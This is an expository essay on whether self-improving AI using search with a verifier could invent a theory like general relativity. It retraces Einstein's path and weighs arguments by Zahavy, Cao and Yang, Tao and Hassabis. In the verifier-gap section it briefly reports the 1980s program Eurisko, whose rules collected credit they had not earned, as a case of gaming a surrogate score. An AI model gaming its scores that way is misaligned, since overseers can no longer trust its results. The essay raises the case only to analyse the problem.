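# Could self-improving AI produce fundamental scientific theories? The dispute and the evidence from mathematics

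## General relativity, search with a verifier, and self-improving AI

Albert Einstein completed general relativity, his theory of gravitation, in November 1915. In this theory, matter and energy curve spacetime, the four-dimensional combination of space and time, and a falling body follows the straightest possible path through it. Isaac Newton had treated gravity as a force that acts instantly across empty space. General relativity is the usual example of a fundamental theory, meaning one that supplies new basic concepts and principles from which the laws of a wide domain follow.

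AI systems have become very good at what looks like a different kind of work, settling open problems in mathematics by producing many candidate arguments and checking them by machine. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic who worked with the company's model Claude, posted a machine-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture that bears on how prime numbers are distributed.

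In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, asked whether a modern AI with only Einstein's knowledge could invent general relativity, and answered no for today's large language models (programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict how it continues). The dispute over this answer involves two questions. The first is whether search with a verifier (any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate answer without human judgment) can reach a fundamental theory at all. The second is whether the answer changes once the systems doing the searching also improve themselves. Someone could think search will never reach such a theory and still expect a self-improving system to succeed by inventing a different method. If search is enough in principle, self-improvement mostly affects how soon it succeeds.

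### How Einstein found the theory

Einstein began from a conflict between two successful theories. In special relativity, which he published in 1905, no signal can travel faster than light, and observers in relative motion disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. In Newton's theory of gravity, if the Sun moved, its pull on the Earth would change at that same instant, which requires all observers to agree on which events are simultaneous. Einstein encountered this conflict in 1907 while writing a review article on relativity.

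Newton's law of gravity looked easy to reconcile with special relativity, and Henri Poincaré and Hermann Minkowski both offered versions that did so. According to Norton's *Einstein for Everyone*, there were if anything too many good versions, all of which differed from Newton's by tiny amounts. In these theories, a body that moves sideways falls a slightly different distance from one that drops straight down. Other physicists knew this and dismissed it as unimportant, but Einstein wanted Galileo's rule that all bodies fall alike to hold exactly.

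In Newton's physics, that rule follows from what looks like a coincidence. A body's inertial mass, which measures how hard it is to accelerate, equals its gravitational mass, which measures how strongly gravity pulls on it. Experimenters had confirmed this to about one part in a billion. Einstein decided that it was not a coincidence. If a closed box in empty space is towed at a steady acceleration, lead and cork released by a physicist inside will "fall" to the floor at the same rate, because the floor is catching up with them. Einstein's principle of equivalence is the claim that the box contains a real gravitational field, not just an imitation of one. *Theory of Relativity*, by the editors of the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, quotes his 1907 description of this as the "complete physical equivalence" between a gravitational field and an accelerated frame of reference.

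The principle was useful because it let Einstein calculate what gravity does to a process by working out what acceleration does to it. A light ray that crosses the towed box curves toward the floor, so gravity bends light. Clocks near the floor run slower than clocks near the ceiling, so gravity slows clocks. Light from the Sun should therefore arrive reddened by about one part in two million. Einstein had these results by the end of 1907, then published nothing more on gravity until 1911. By 1912 he had a theory of unchanging gravitational fields in which the speed of light varied with location and replaced Newton's gravitational potential, a single number at each point.

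Einstein's next step came from a spinning disc, which Norton explains with rulers. When a disc ten feet across is at rest, ten one-foot rulers span it and about 31 go round the rim, as Euclid's geometry requires. When a disc of the same width is spinning fast, the rulers along the rim lie in the direction of motion, so by special relativity they shorten and more than 31 of them fit. The rulers laid across the disc don't shorten, so the circumference measures more than π times the diameter and Euclid's geometry doesn't hold. Since rotation is a kind of acceleration, and acceleration is equivalent to gravity, this gave Einstein a link between gravity and geometry.

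Einstein moved to Zurich in August 1912 and there saw where the link led. The editors of the Collected Papers of Albert Einstein, in *Research Notes on Relativity*, trace the insight to Carl Friedrich Gauss's theory of curved surfaces, which Einstein had met as a student. Gauss let the coordinates on a surface be arbitrary labels and added a rule for turning differences between labels into real distances. The four-dimensional version of that rule is

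$$ds^2 = \sum_{\mu\nu} g_{\mu\nu}\,dx^\mu dx^\nu$$

where the quantities $g_{\mu\nu}$, ten independent functions that together make up the metric tensor, take over from Newton's single potential. Einstein did not know how to do physics with such an object. Marcel Grossmann, an old classmate and by then professor of geometry in Zurich, went through the literature and found that Bernhard Riemann, Elwin Christoffel, Gregorio Ricci and Tullio Levi-Civita had already worked out the mathematics.

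The two still lacked field equations, the rule for which metric a given arrangement of matter produces. Straumann (2011), in *Einstein's 'Zürich Notebook' and his Journey to General Relativity*, lists the tests that Einstein set. The equations had to give Newton's results for weak fields and slow bodies, conserve energy and momentum, satisfy the equivalence principle, and keep the same form in every coordinate system, a property called general covariance.

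Einstein's research notebook from that winter survives, and the right answer is very nearly in it. With Grossmann's help Einstein tried

$$R_{\mu\nu} = -\kappa T_{\mu\nu}$$

where $R_{\mu\nu}$, the Ricci tensor, measures curvature, $T_{\mu\nu}$ describes the energy and momentum of matter, and κ is a constant proportional to Newton's. Straumann follows the calculation page by page. Together with energy conservation, the equation in its weak-field form forces the density of ordinary matter to be the same everywhere, which leaves no room for a star. Einstein cured this in the weak-field version by subtracting half of a term called the trace, and the cured equation is exactly the weak-field form of the theory of 1915. Then Einstein dropped it. It implied that space around a weak, unchanging mass is slightly curved, and Einstein was convinced from the earlier work on static fields that such space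 is flat. The curvature is harmless, since it makes no difference to slow-moving bodies and Newton's results come out anyway. Einstein saw that three years later.

Another page of the notebook holds half of the Ricci tensor under the label "probable gravitation tensor". Janssen and Renn (2015) point out in *Arch and scaffold* that this gives the equations Einstein published on November 4, 1915. They attribute his rejection of it in 1912–13 to a different and rather subtle mistake. To compare such equations with Newton's, one picks convenient coordinates, and physicists today treat that choice like the choice of a map projection. Einstein built it into the theory as a permanent restriction. Under the restriction, a rotating frame no longer solved the equations, and Einstein needed it to, because the forces felt in a rotating frame were supposed to be gravitational. Historians still disagree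 about how much each mistake mattered.

In June 1913 Einstein and Grossmann published a different theory, known as *Entwurf* ("outline") after the first word of its German title. It had the metric, the mathematics of curved spacetime and the correct law for how matter moves in a given gravitational field, but its field equations were wrong. Einstein had constructed them to satisfy energy conservation and the Newtonian limit, and they held only in special coordinates. That summer he found an argument, now called the hole argument, that seemed to show this restriction was unavoidable. If the equations held in all coordinates, one could smoothly shuffle the solution inside a region empty of matter, leave everything outside unchanged, and get a second solution for the same matter. Matter would then fail to determine gravity. The argument fails because the two solutions agree on every observable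 meeting of particles and so describe the same physical situation. Einstein realized this only after he had finished the final equations.

*Albert Einstein's 1916 Review Article on General Relativity* (Sauer, 2004) describes how the Entwurf theory failed in 1915. Einstein had known since 1913 that the theory got Mercury's orbit wrong. In the spring of 1915, Levi-Civita found a flaw in Einstein's derivation of the equations. In September, Einstein discovered that a rotating frame did not solve them; earlier checks had contained trivial algebra errors. Soon afterward, a supposed proof that the equations were the only possible ones also failed.

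Four short papers followed on four successive Thursdays in November. On the 4th Einstein went back to the half-tensor of the notebook. On the 11th came fully covariant equations, bought with a speculative assumption that all matter is electromagnetic. On the 18th Einstein used them to account for the anomaly in Mercury's orbit. On the 25th a trace term made the speculation unnecessary:

$$R_{\mu\nu} = -\kappa\left(T_{\mu\nu} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,g_{\mu\nu}T\right)$$

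In later life Einstein often said that only the search for the most natural mathematics could have led to these equations. Janssen and Renn disagree. On their reading, Einstein kept most of the Entwurf framework and changed its definition of the gravitational field. Einstein had defined the field by a single term, the gradient of the metric, by analogy with electric fields. The November papers replaced that term with a sum of three such terms, and Einstein called the old definition a "fateful prejudice". Putting the new definition into the old framework gives the equations of November 4. The documents do not establish whether the physics or the mathematics first led Einstein back to them.

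### Hilbert's part, and what was already there

David Hilbert, the leading mathematician of the day, heard Einstein lecture on the Entwurf theory in Göttingen over a week in the summer of 1915, and then began working on a combined theory of gravity and electromagnetism. Hilbert presented field equations on November 20, five days before Einstein's final paper, and his printed article, published in March 1916, contains essentially the same equations as Einstein's. For a long time, Hilbert therefore appeared to have found the equations at the same time as Einstein or before him.

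Corry, Renn and Stachel (1997), in *Belated decision in the Hilbert-Einstein priority dispute*, revised the history using a set of printer's proofs of Hilbert's article. The theory in the proofs is not generally covariant, and the explicit field equations are absent. The proofs are stamped December 6, after Einstein's last paper. Sauer (1998), in *The Relativity of Discovery*, concluded that they rule out the possibility that Einstein borrowed from Hilbert for the last step. Winterberg, in *On The Hilbert-Einstein Priority Dispute*, objected that someone had cut away a third of a sheet, so the proofs are not evidence of what Hilbert had. The missing part could have contained the equations, but it could hardly have removed the restriction on coordinates, which Janssen and Renn find in the surviving text, where Hilbert still accepts the hole argument.

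For the question about AI, who won matters less than what Hilbert did with Einstein's idea of treating the metric as the gravitational field. Starting from that idea, Hilbert took only five months after the lectures to choose the right starting quantity, the curvature scalar, from which the correct field equations follow by a standard procedure. Once somebody has supplied the concept, a first-rate mathematician can apparently do much of the remaining work quickly.

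Much of the rest also existed already. Physicists had the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, Minkowski's four-dimensional spacetime, a tensor description of energy and momentum, and electromagnetism as a model of a field theory. Mathematicians had curved geometry in any number of dimensions and, by 1901, a complete calculus for it. Einstein treated the equality of the masses as a principle, reasoned from acceleration to geometry, and identified the metric with gravity. The field equations came last and took the longest.

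Einstein was also partly wrong about what the principles were for. He wanted them to make all motion relative, including rotation. Norton reports a growing consensus that the finished theory does not do this in any interesting sense, and Janssen and Renn call general covariance an empty victory when judged by that aim. Einstein reached a superb account of gravity while looking for something slightly different.

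### New terms and hard answers

Identifying gravity with the metric was a conceptual breakthrough, an advance that changes the terms in which people state a problem. Before it, physicists could sensibly ask what force pulls on a falling apple and how fast that force travels. Afterward, they asked about the geometry of spacetime near the Earth and no longer had reason to choose among repaired versions of Newton's force law.

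The four-color theorem, by comparison, states that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that no two neighboring countries share one. The question dates from the 1850s. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken answered it in 1976 by reducing it to well over a thousand cases and having a computer work through them. The problem was extremely hard, but they solved it in existing terms, without changing the meaning of "map", "neighbor" or "color".

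In *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?*, Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between three classes of discovery in physics: new solutions or capabilities, new equations or laws, and new mathematical frameworks. They put general relativity in the third class, and give only a question mark in place of examples by AI. The classes are rough, as they warn. They list the Standard Model of particle physics under new equations, but elsewhere in the article they group it with relativity as a principle-based theory.

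The Schwarzschild metric is the hardest case to classify as a breakthrough or an answer. Within months of Einstein's final paper, Karl Schwarzschild found an exact solution of the field equations for the space around a single round mass. Formally, he was working within Einstein's framework, but his solution led to the idea of black holes and their horizons, which changed how physicists understood the framework itself. It seems fair to say that Schwarzschild supplied a formula in 1916 and that others developed the concept of a black hole over several decades by working out what the formula meant. If so, a machine that produced the same formula would have supplied the answer and left the conceptual work to its readers.

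### Search with a verifier

AI's mathematical results come from a loop with four steps. A generator, now usually a language model, proposes candidates. A verifier checks each one, and the program selects those that pass or score well. The program then learns from the selected candidates, either by giving them to the generator as material for new attempts or by retraining the generator to make similar proposals more likely.

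A toy problem illustrates the whole process. From the whole numbers 1 to 9, choose as many as possible so that no three are evenly spaced. (The numbers 2, 5 and 8 would break the rule.) The verifier checks whether the number halfway between any pair in a proposed set is also in the set. If so, the score is zero; otherwise the score is the size of the set. Suppose the generator proposes {1, 2, 4, 5}. This set scores four but can't be extended, since adding any of the other five numbers creates an evenly spaced triple. The program keeps it anyway and has the generator produce variations. One variation swaps 5 for 8, which still scores four. Adding 9 then gives {1, 2, 4, 8, 9}, which scores five. That is the best possible score, as a computer can confirm by trying all 84 sets of six. If the program goes through many larger versions of the problem and retrains the generator on the highest-scoring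 sets, the generator will start to propose sets with clumps and gaps on its first attempts.

Serious systems also combine search with a verifier. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024, searched for proofs and used a proof checker to verify them. AlphaEvolve, also from DeepMind, mutates computer programs and scores them by running them.

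In the toy problem, a person chose the numbers, the idea of even spacing and the score, and no step of the loop revises any of these. Einstein's work after August 1912 was roughly similar, with candidate equations and a list of tests, and Zahavy describes the collaboration with Grossmann as essentially a search. But by that August, Einstein already had the metric as the thing to search over. The previous five years are much harder to describe as a loop, because it is unclear what the candidates would have been or how they would have been scored.

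### What Lean checks

Lean, a programming language that Leonardo de Moura began developing in 2013, is the most trusted verifier in mathematics. A user writes definitions, a statement and a proof in Lean's notation, and a program checks that each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, definitions and earlier steps. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or how many attempts failed first, so Lean is well suited to a loop in which most attempts fail.

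Lean does not ensure that a formal statement means what its author intended. If someone defines a term carelessly, Lean may accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. It also does not measure whether a theorem is interesting or a definition is good. Lean can also have bugs. In 2026 somebody announced a Lean-verified disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. The proof exploited a bug and failed once the developers fixed Lean.

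In physics, a correct derivation can still rest on assumptions that don't match the world. In 2025, Joseph Tooby-Smith used Lean to find an error in a 2006 paper on a particle physics model that has two Higgs doublets instead of the Standard Model's one. Lean could expose the faulty derivation, but testing whether the second doublet exists requires particle colliders.

Einstein made mistakes on both sides of this gap. Lean catches errors like the algebra slips in the rotation check and the false proof of uniqueness, and catching them in 1913 or 1914 might have saved him a year or more. But his belief that space around a weak static mass is flat was a premise. If he had entered it as one, Lean would have confirmed that the correct equations contradict it. Zahavy thinks current systems could in theory get around this by trying different subsets of the assumptions and discarding the bad one.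 That would work only if the bad one were on the list. Zahavy's list of Einstein's requirements has seven items, which gives only 128 subsets to try, but flat space isn't one of the seven. It was implicit in what Einstein took "gives Newton's results" to mean.

### Recursive self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which an AI system improves AI systems, including its own successors, and the improved systems are better at making the next improvement. Suppose a laboratory needs twelve months to develop each new model, and an AI assistant that writes code and runs experiments cuts this to six. If every later model also takes six months, the assistant has sped up AI research only once. If development time instead keeps falling, from six months to three and then to six weeks, because each model does more of the work on its successor and does it better, the process is recursive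 self-improvement.

Even a closed loop doesn't necessarily accelerate. The time to build each generation is the amount of research required divided by how fast the previous generation can do it. If both double each time, the systems keep improving, but each generation takes as long to build as the last. The process speeds up only if research speed grows faster than the amount of research required. Whether it does is an empirical question that the definition doesn't settle.

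In the "learn" step of search with a verifier, the generator trains on its own successes, so in a plain sense it improves itself. But getting better at finding sets of numbers without evenly spaced triples does not make it better at building generators. The search loop and the self-improvement loop join when the candidates are designs or training methods for AI systems and the verifier tests how well the resulting systems perform. What the improved systems become good at depends heavily on that test.

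## The case that search with a verifier cannot produce a new theory

Some people who doubt that search can produce a new theory build search systems themselves. Zahavy, who worked on AlphaProof, thinks a language model could plausibly derive general relativity if given the physical assumptions Einstein had in 1915. But in a January 2026 paper, Zahavy argues that the model could not have come up with those assumptions.

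### Experience, jump and axioms

Zahavy starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. It shows a cycle in which the theorist jumps from sense experience to a system of axioms, deduces theorems from them, and compares the theorems with experience. AI is now good at the deductions. But axioms are premises, so nobody can deduce them, and Zahavy asks what other kind of reasoning could have produced them.

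Zahavy's answer draws on the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who distinguished three kinds of inference. Peirce illustrated them with a bag of beans, using a rule (all the beans in this bag are white), a case (these beans came from this bag) and a result (these beans are white). Deduction infers the result from the rule and the case, and the result must be true if they are. Induction infers the rule from cases and results. Someone who draws many handfuls and sees only white beans concludes that the whole bag is white. Abduction starts from a result that needs explaining. Someone who finds white beans on a table and knows that the bag nearby holds only white ones guesses that the beans came from that bag.

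Zahavy accepts that machines can do deduction, citing systems like AlphaProof, and induction, since training a neural network means fitting general patterns to many examples. But Zahavy argues that Einstein's jump was neither, so it was abduction, and that language models have no mechanism for abduction.

The bean example makes abduction look easier than it was for Einstein. Someone who guesses where the beans came from already knows the rule about the bag, just as a doctor who infers measles from a rash already knows that measles causes one. Language models make inferences of that sort all the time. Einstein had to infer a new rule, the principle of equivalence. The whole argument depends on this kind of abduction, but Zahavy's definition covers it only in a parenthesis, as inferring "a new Rule" instead of a case.

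### How much Einstein had to go on

Zahavy's main opponent is the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has argued that discovery is a form of data compression because a scientist looks for a short program that reproduces many observations. Zahavy replies that before Einstein's general theory of relativity in 1915, there was hardly anything left to compress. Newton's laws fitted almost every measurement. The one known anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they named Vulcan. A machine that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have found almost no error to reduce. The measurement of starlight bending near the Sun, which convinced many people of Einstein's theory, came years later.

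One could answer that Einstein was compressing the laws themselves by treating inertia and gravity as one thing. Zahavy responds that this simplicity was visible only at the end. Before that, the theory got more complicated, with abandoned tensors and wrong equations, and a machine that selected for short descriptions might well have chosen Vulcan.

Observations were scarce, as Zahavy says, but Einstein did have an error signal, because special relativity contradicted Newton's theory of gravity. Zahavy concedes that an AI could plausibly flag this contradiction, much as it flags a bug in a program. But the contradiction didn't show what to change. A verifier that tested candidates for consistency and fit to the data would have passed Poincaré's and Minkowski's repaired versions of Newton's law. Einstein rejected them because he thought all bodies should fall exactly alike, a requirement he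 had to add himself. This seems a much better argument against search than the shortage of data.

### The falling observer and world models

Zahavy argues that Einstein made the jump, which the data didn't force, by imagining physical situations and examining what they would be like from inside. Einstein called his realization that a person falling from a roof feels no gravity "the happiest thought of my life." Zahavy classes this as manipulative abduction, the philosopher Lorenzo Magnani's term for reasoning that works by doing things, here to an imagined object. The thinker first simulates a situation to get an observation, then looks for the best explanation of it.

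According to Zahavy, AI researchers already test the second stage with the puzzles of the ARC benchmark. A solver sees two to five pairs of colored grids and must infer the hidden rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other. Zahavy says this takes an abductive leap, because there are too few examples for statistics and no instructions to deduce from. Language models now solve many of these puzzles, so either they can make such leaps or the puzzles don't require them. The evidence on abduction is thin in any case, and it doesn't establish that language models lack the ability. *LLMs Can See the Smoke but not the Fire* (Steiglechner, Mahler and Lohmann, 2026), which introduced a new test of abduction in July, describes language models' capacity for it as poorly understood.

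The argument therefore depends mostly on the first stage, simulation. Zahavy argues that a language model processes words about falling but has no contact with falling things, so it can't have the experience from which the jump begins. Zahavy's proposed remedy is a world model, an AI system that learns how an environment behaves and can predict what happens next. Watching videos isn't enough, since a video generator such as Google's Veo shows a dropped apple falling because apples in its training videos usually fall. Google's Genie generates environments in which a user or an AI agent can act, and Zahavy hopes that later versions, with consistent physics, will let an AI cut the elevator cable and see what happens.

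Zahavy's conclusion is limited to current language models, though the title and abstract suggest that the argument excludes all of them, and the abstract uses the phrase "structurally incapable". The reason given, a lack of sensory grounding, applies to models trained only on text, and many large models now also train on images and video. Zahavy would presumably still exclude those that cannot run experiments, but a language model that can run them in a simulator is not clearly excluded. The structural limit therefore comes from one way of building and training these systems, which developers can change.

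It is also unclear what the simulation would contribute. Everything that happens in Einstein's towed box follows from Newton's laws, so a physicist could work it out on paper. Einstein presumably imagined falling off a roof without ever having done so. A world model that simulated lead and cork perfectly would reproduce the match between acceleration and gravity, but nothing in it would show that the match was more than a coincidence. Zahavy quotes Einstein's remark that words seemed to play no part in his thinking, but that describes how one physicist reached the theory and doesn't rule out reaching it through text.

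Zahavy suggests that an inventing machine may also need strong beliefs about how the world should be structured, like Johannes Kepler's near-religious conviction that the Sun belonged at the center. That looks closer to what Einstein had and the others lacked. A machine could also, in principle, have such beliefs without a simulated elevator.

### The vocabulary gap

Cao and Yang's case against search, in *Beyond Fixed Representations* (July 2026), doesn't depend on sensation. Any search needs a language for writing down candidates, and in today's systems someone supplies that language in advance. Cao and Yang use "vocabulary gap" to mean the difficulty of inventing new basic concepts ("primitives") and keeping them for later use. Their examples of primitives include negative numbers, entropy and the gene.

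They also define when a new primitive π is worth having. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the old language and $\mathcal{L}'$ the same language with π added. Let $L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f)$ be the length of the shortest solution to task $f$ that a search with budget $B$ can find in the old language, and count it as infinite if the search finds none. For a family of tasks $F$, the first condition, amortized compression, is

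$$L_{\mathcal{L}}(\pi) + \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}'}(f) < \sum_{f \in F} L^B_{\mathcal{L}}(f)$$

The concept's definition and the solutions that use it must be shorter in total than the solutions without it. The second condition, feasibility extension, is that the concept must let the search solve some tasks in the family that it could not solve before, so the length of their solutions goes from infinite to finite.

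Suppose a system writes programs in a language that has addition and loops but no multiplication, and its search can find programs of up to 60 symbols. It is given ten problems about the areas of rooms and two about the volumes of boxes. Each multiplication has to be written as a loop of repeated additions, which takes 30 symbols. An area program needs one multiplication and 20 other symbols, for a total of 50, so the search can find it. A volume program needs two multiplications and 25 other symbols, for a total of 85, which is over the limit.

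Now the system defines "multiply" once, which takes 30 symbols, and each later use takes 5. Each area program shrinks to 25 symbols, so the ten of them plus the definition take 280 symbols instead of 500. The two volume programs shrink to 35 symbols each, short enough for the search to find. Multiplication therefore meets both conditions. With only one area problem, it would have failed the first, because the definition and the program together would take 55 symbols instead of 50.

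(The comparison of 280 with 500 leaves out the volume problems on purpose. Read literally, the first condition counts them at infinite length before the change, and then any concept that makes the whole family solvable passes, however long its definition. This is easy to repair by comparing only the tasks that were solvable all along.)

### What "recombination" excludes

Cao and Yang make the common criticism that AI merely recombines existing ideas. They cite several recent analyses in which language models' research ideas were narrow and mostly combinations of earlier ones. They distinguish combining concepts from inventing them, because concepts must already exist before they can be combined.

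Their own formula blurs this distinction, because it treats an invention as a recombination of old concepts that is worth naming. The first term, $L_{\mathcal{L}}(\pi)$, is the length of the new concept's definition in the old language. Multiplication in the example qualifies even though it is defined using only additions and loops. A concept that could not be expressed in the old language would make this term infinite, so it could never qualify.

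People also recombine existing ideas. The economist Brian Arthur, whom Cao and Yang cite, argues that new technology is largely a recombination of existing parts. Einstein's metric was also an existing mathematical object, which he put to a new use. In a footnote, Cao and Yang accept that giving an old symbol a new and lasting meaning counts as creating a concept. With that allowance, it is hard to name a human discovery that isn't recombination. The objection needs to be more specific, namely that AI systems don't pick out the few combinations that deserve a name, or don't keep them.

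Cao and Yang have a good point about keeping abstractions. A model may devise a helpful one during a task, but it disappears when the session ends unless something stores it. They also offer a thought experiment about picking abstractions out, in which a model with no mathematical training is shown five apples, seven chairs and three people. They ask whether it would form the concept of number and go on using it. They answer that no current system does this, but they report no experiment. They acknowledge that DreamCoder, a program that builds its own library of reusable functions, does something similar within narrow limits.

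The formula also implies that more computing power could, in principle, make up for missing concepts. If the search in the example could reach programs of 85 symbols, it would solve the volume problems without ever defining multiplication. So the second condition depends on the computing budget, and a concept that is indispensable to a small search may be only a convenience to a larger one. But with ten symbols to choose from, there are $10^{25}$ times as many programs of 85 symbols as of 60, which is far too many for a blind search. A trained generator doesn't search blindly, though only experiments can show how much its training narrows the search.

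### The verifier gap

Both conditions refer to $F$, the family of tasks, which was given in the example. A scientist with a new concept doesn't have such a list of tasks. Cao and Yang use "verifier gap" to mean the difficulty of judging a concept whose value will appear only through later use.

They distinguish this problem from mere delay. A drug candidate may need years of slow, expensive trials, but everyone knows in advance what would count as success, and that standard doesn't change. With a new concept, the tasks that would justify it may not exist yet, because people need the concept to think of them. Suppose the system in the example had met only one area problem so far. A verifier that compared lengths would have discarded multiplication, leaving the system worse off when it later had to calculate volumes.

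In 1912, a verifier could have missed the value of the metric, the central concept of general relativity. A verifier that rewarded short descriptions would have given the metric a lower score because it used ten functions where Newton's theory used one. Many of the metric's later uses, such as the study of black holes, involved problems that nobody was trying to solve at the time.

Cao and Yang rank AI systems by how far they can invent their own concepts and revise their standards for judging them. An ordinary chatbot answers within a fixed vocabulary. AlphaEvolve and similar programs add a loop that improves candidates, but someone else supplies the vocabulary and the verifier. DreamCoder extends its vocabulary a little, but its designers chose the verifier. The highest level is for a system that does both, and Cao and Yang find no current system there. They argue that bigger models, longer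 contexts and more computing improve search but don't necessarily bring a system closer to that level.

One possible remedy is a surrogate verifier, an easily computed estimate of a concept's eventual value. It could measure, for example, how much the concept shortens descriptions of data the system hasn't seen. But a system that optimizes such an estimate hard enough will find ways to score well without producing anything useful. This happened in Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s that could rewrite its own rules of thumb, when some of the rules began to collect credit they had not earned. Cao and Yang therefore want people to correct the estimates against real results as they come in.

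The verifier gap is probably the sceptics' strongest point, and it applies directly to the loop behind AI's mathematical results, which learns only from what its verifier accepts. But people face the same gap. Nobody in 1912 could calculate how useful the metric would turn out to be, and Einstein bet on it anyway. The gap shows that a fixed verifier could not have made that choice, but not that a machine couldn't make a bet of its own, as human scientists do.

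### Structural limits

Cao and Yang mention a 2026 result by Salman Avestimehr, Ken Duffy and Muriel Médard that comes close to proving that the loop can't get beyond its starting point. If a system retrains only on what it can already generate, in a way that never adds anything to that range, then it can't discover anything outside the range. The conclusion follows easily from the assumption. But language models assign some probability, however small, to every possible sequence of words, including the text of Einstein's 1915 papers, so strictly speaking nothing that people can write down is outside their range. In practice, some texts are so improbable that no one will ever see a model produce them.

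Experiments can measure that kind of limit. Tong et al. (2026), in *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, trained models to find shortest paths on maps. The models did well on maps they had never seen, but failed consistently when the paths got longer. The coverage of the training data limited what the models could do. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, made training more stable but did not extend those limits. This is evidence for the sceptics, though finding paths on maps is very different from physics.

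Even the structural critics don't say that no machine could produce a new theory. Zahavy recommends world models. Cao and Yang recommend training that rewards useful new concepts, data on how people arrived at old ones, and a permanent store for new concepts that prove useful. The structural critics disagree with the more optimistic sceptics mainly about how much of the present design would have to change.

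### Missing ingredients

An interview about creativity with Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, prompted Zahavy's inquiry. Hassabis accepts much of Zahavy's description of the problem but is far more confident of a solution. At Davos in early 2026, as heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO* reported, he said that an AI has to produce groundbreaking conjectures of its own, like a new Einstein, and not just solve an equation or settle a conjecture. He said current systems had a "goldfish brain", because what they look up doesn't change the model and is gone after the session. He listed continual learning, more efficient use of context and long-term planning as the missing parts, and he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means a system with all the cognitive abilities that humans have, in five to ten years. In a June interview, carried in Chinese by Sina's *让AI像爱因斯坦*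 (2026), he again said that the next hurdle for AI was to begin asking questions.

By October, Hassabis had shortened his forecast for AGI to two or three years. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. He still treats inventing a theory as the standard, and has proposed testing whether an AI can derive general relativity from what was known in 1911. Since his definition of AGI includes whatever abilities Einstein used, he is in effect predicting that machines will have them by about 2028 or 2029. He gave this forecast after the first of the autumn's mathematical results and before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

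The mathematician Terence Tao pointed to a different weakness, the inability of AI tools to build on partial progress as human mathematicians do. In March 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Terence Tao*, that AI excels at breadth and human experts at depth. He compared open problems to cliffs of unknown height in the dark, and AI tools to machines that can jump two meters. The machines reach the top of every low wall that people had overlooked, but they can't jump partway up a higher one, hold on, and jump again from there. A model in a new session has no memory of its earlier work to build on.

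Tao said AI had helped solve about 50 of the roughly 1,100 problems on a list by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but hardly anyone had written about nearly all of those 50. In systematic trials, a tool solved any given problem only 1 or 2 percent of the time. He said that in top-journal papers, mathematicians usually handle about 80 percent of a problem with existing methods and invent something new for the rest, and he had not yet seen AI do the inventing.

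Unlike Zahavy, Tao thought AI had made ideas almost effortless to generate, and that the bottleneck was now judging them. Whether an idea is fruitful depends on what others later do with it, so he doubted that reinforcement learning could ever teach this judgment the way it teaches problem solving. If Tao is right, a machine might produce something like the principle of equivalence among thousands of other proposals without anyone noticing.

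The success rates went out of date quickly. In *Math 2.0*, slides for a lecture at Caltech on October 9, Tao (2026) described a new era of "proof abundance", in which people with no special expertise can increasingly get AI to solve open problems. He had planned the lecture more than a year earlier as "Machine Assisted Proof", but changed it significantly because of recent events. He called AI astounding at some tasks but inadequate at those that are subjective, depend on the real world or have little data, which is a different complaint from the one in March. Finding a new theory of nature has all three features, so his later view is hardly more optimistic about physics. At the end of October, Tao (2026), in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*, shared a report by Britain's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences, which expects people to remain essential for finding promising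 questions and providing key ideas.

In *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* (Schneier on Security, August 2026), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and the mathematician Kasra Rafi sorted AI's mathematical results into two kinds. Some were counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove. Others applied known techniques where no expert had thought to use them. They considered both kinds creative, but had not yet seen an AI develop a substantial new conceptual framework to solve a problem. They were confident that this would happen someday, and guessed "sooner rather than later". Jeannot's *The Industrialization of Research*, published in June 2026, called AI's capacity for paradigm shifts unproven.

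These claims are about what AI had done by the summer of 2026, so a single framework built by an AI would disprove them. Zahavy's argument is harder to refute. If the AI had worked with a simulated world, Zahavy could count its success as support. Only a framework built by a system that had learned from text alone would refute it.

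## The case that a new theory can be found by search

People who think search could find a new theory usually start from the compression account of discovery, Schmidhuber's view that a theory is a short program that reproduces the observations. On this view, a machine can score a theory by the length of its program and find a good one by trying enough programs in a sensible order.

### Theories as short programs

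The usual score is called minimum description length. For a theory $T$ and data $D$, it is

$$L(T) + L(D \mid T)$$

where $L(T)$ is the number of bits (binary digits) it takes to write the theory down, and $L(D \mid T)$ is the number it takes to write the data for someone who already has the theory. The theory with the smallest total wins.

Suppose someone times a thousand falling stones and records each result in 20 bits, for a total of 20,000. Stating that distance grows with the square of time might take 100 bits. After that, only the measurement errors need recording, at perhaps 3 bits per stone, so the total drops to 3,100. A rival law that takes 500 bits to state and leaves the same errors would be worse, with a total of 3,500.

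Cao and Yang count a concept as useful only if its definition saves more length than it adds, which is the same kind of calculation that compression uses. A supporter of compression can therefore treat filling the vocabulary gap as part of the search.

Finding a short theory also takes surprisingly little data. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) explains that at most $2^k$ rules have descriptions of $k$ bits or fewer, so there are few short rules to eliminate. If the true rule takes $k$ bits, a learner that always picks the shortest rule consistent with its examples needs on the order of $k/\varepsilon$ examples to get at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new cases wrong. For a 1,000-bit law and a 1 percent error rate, that is around 100,000 examples.

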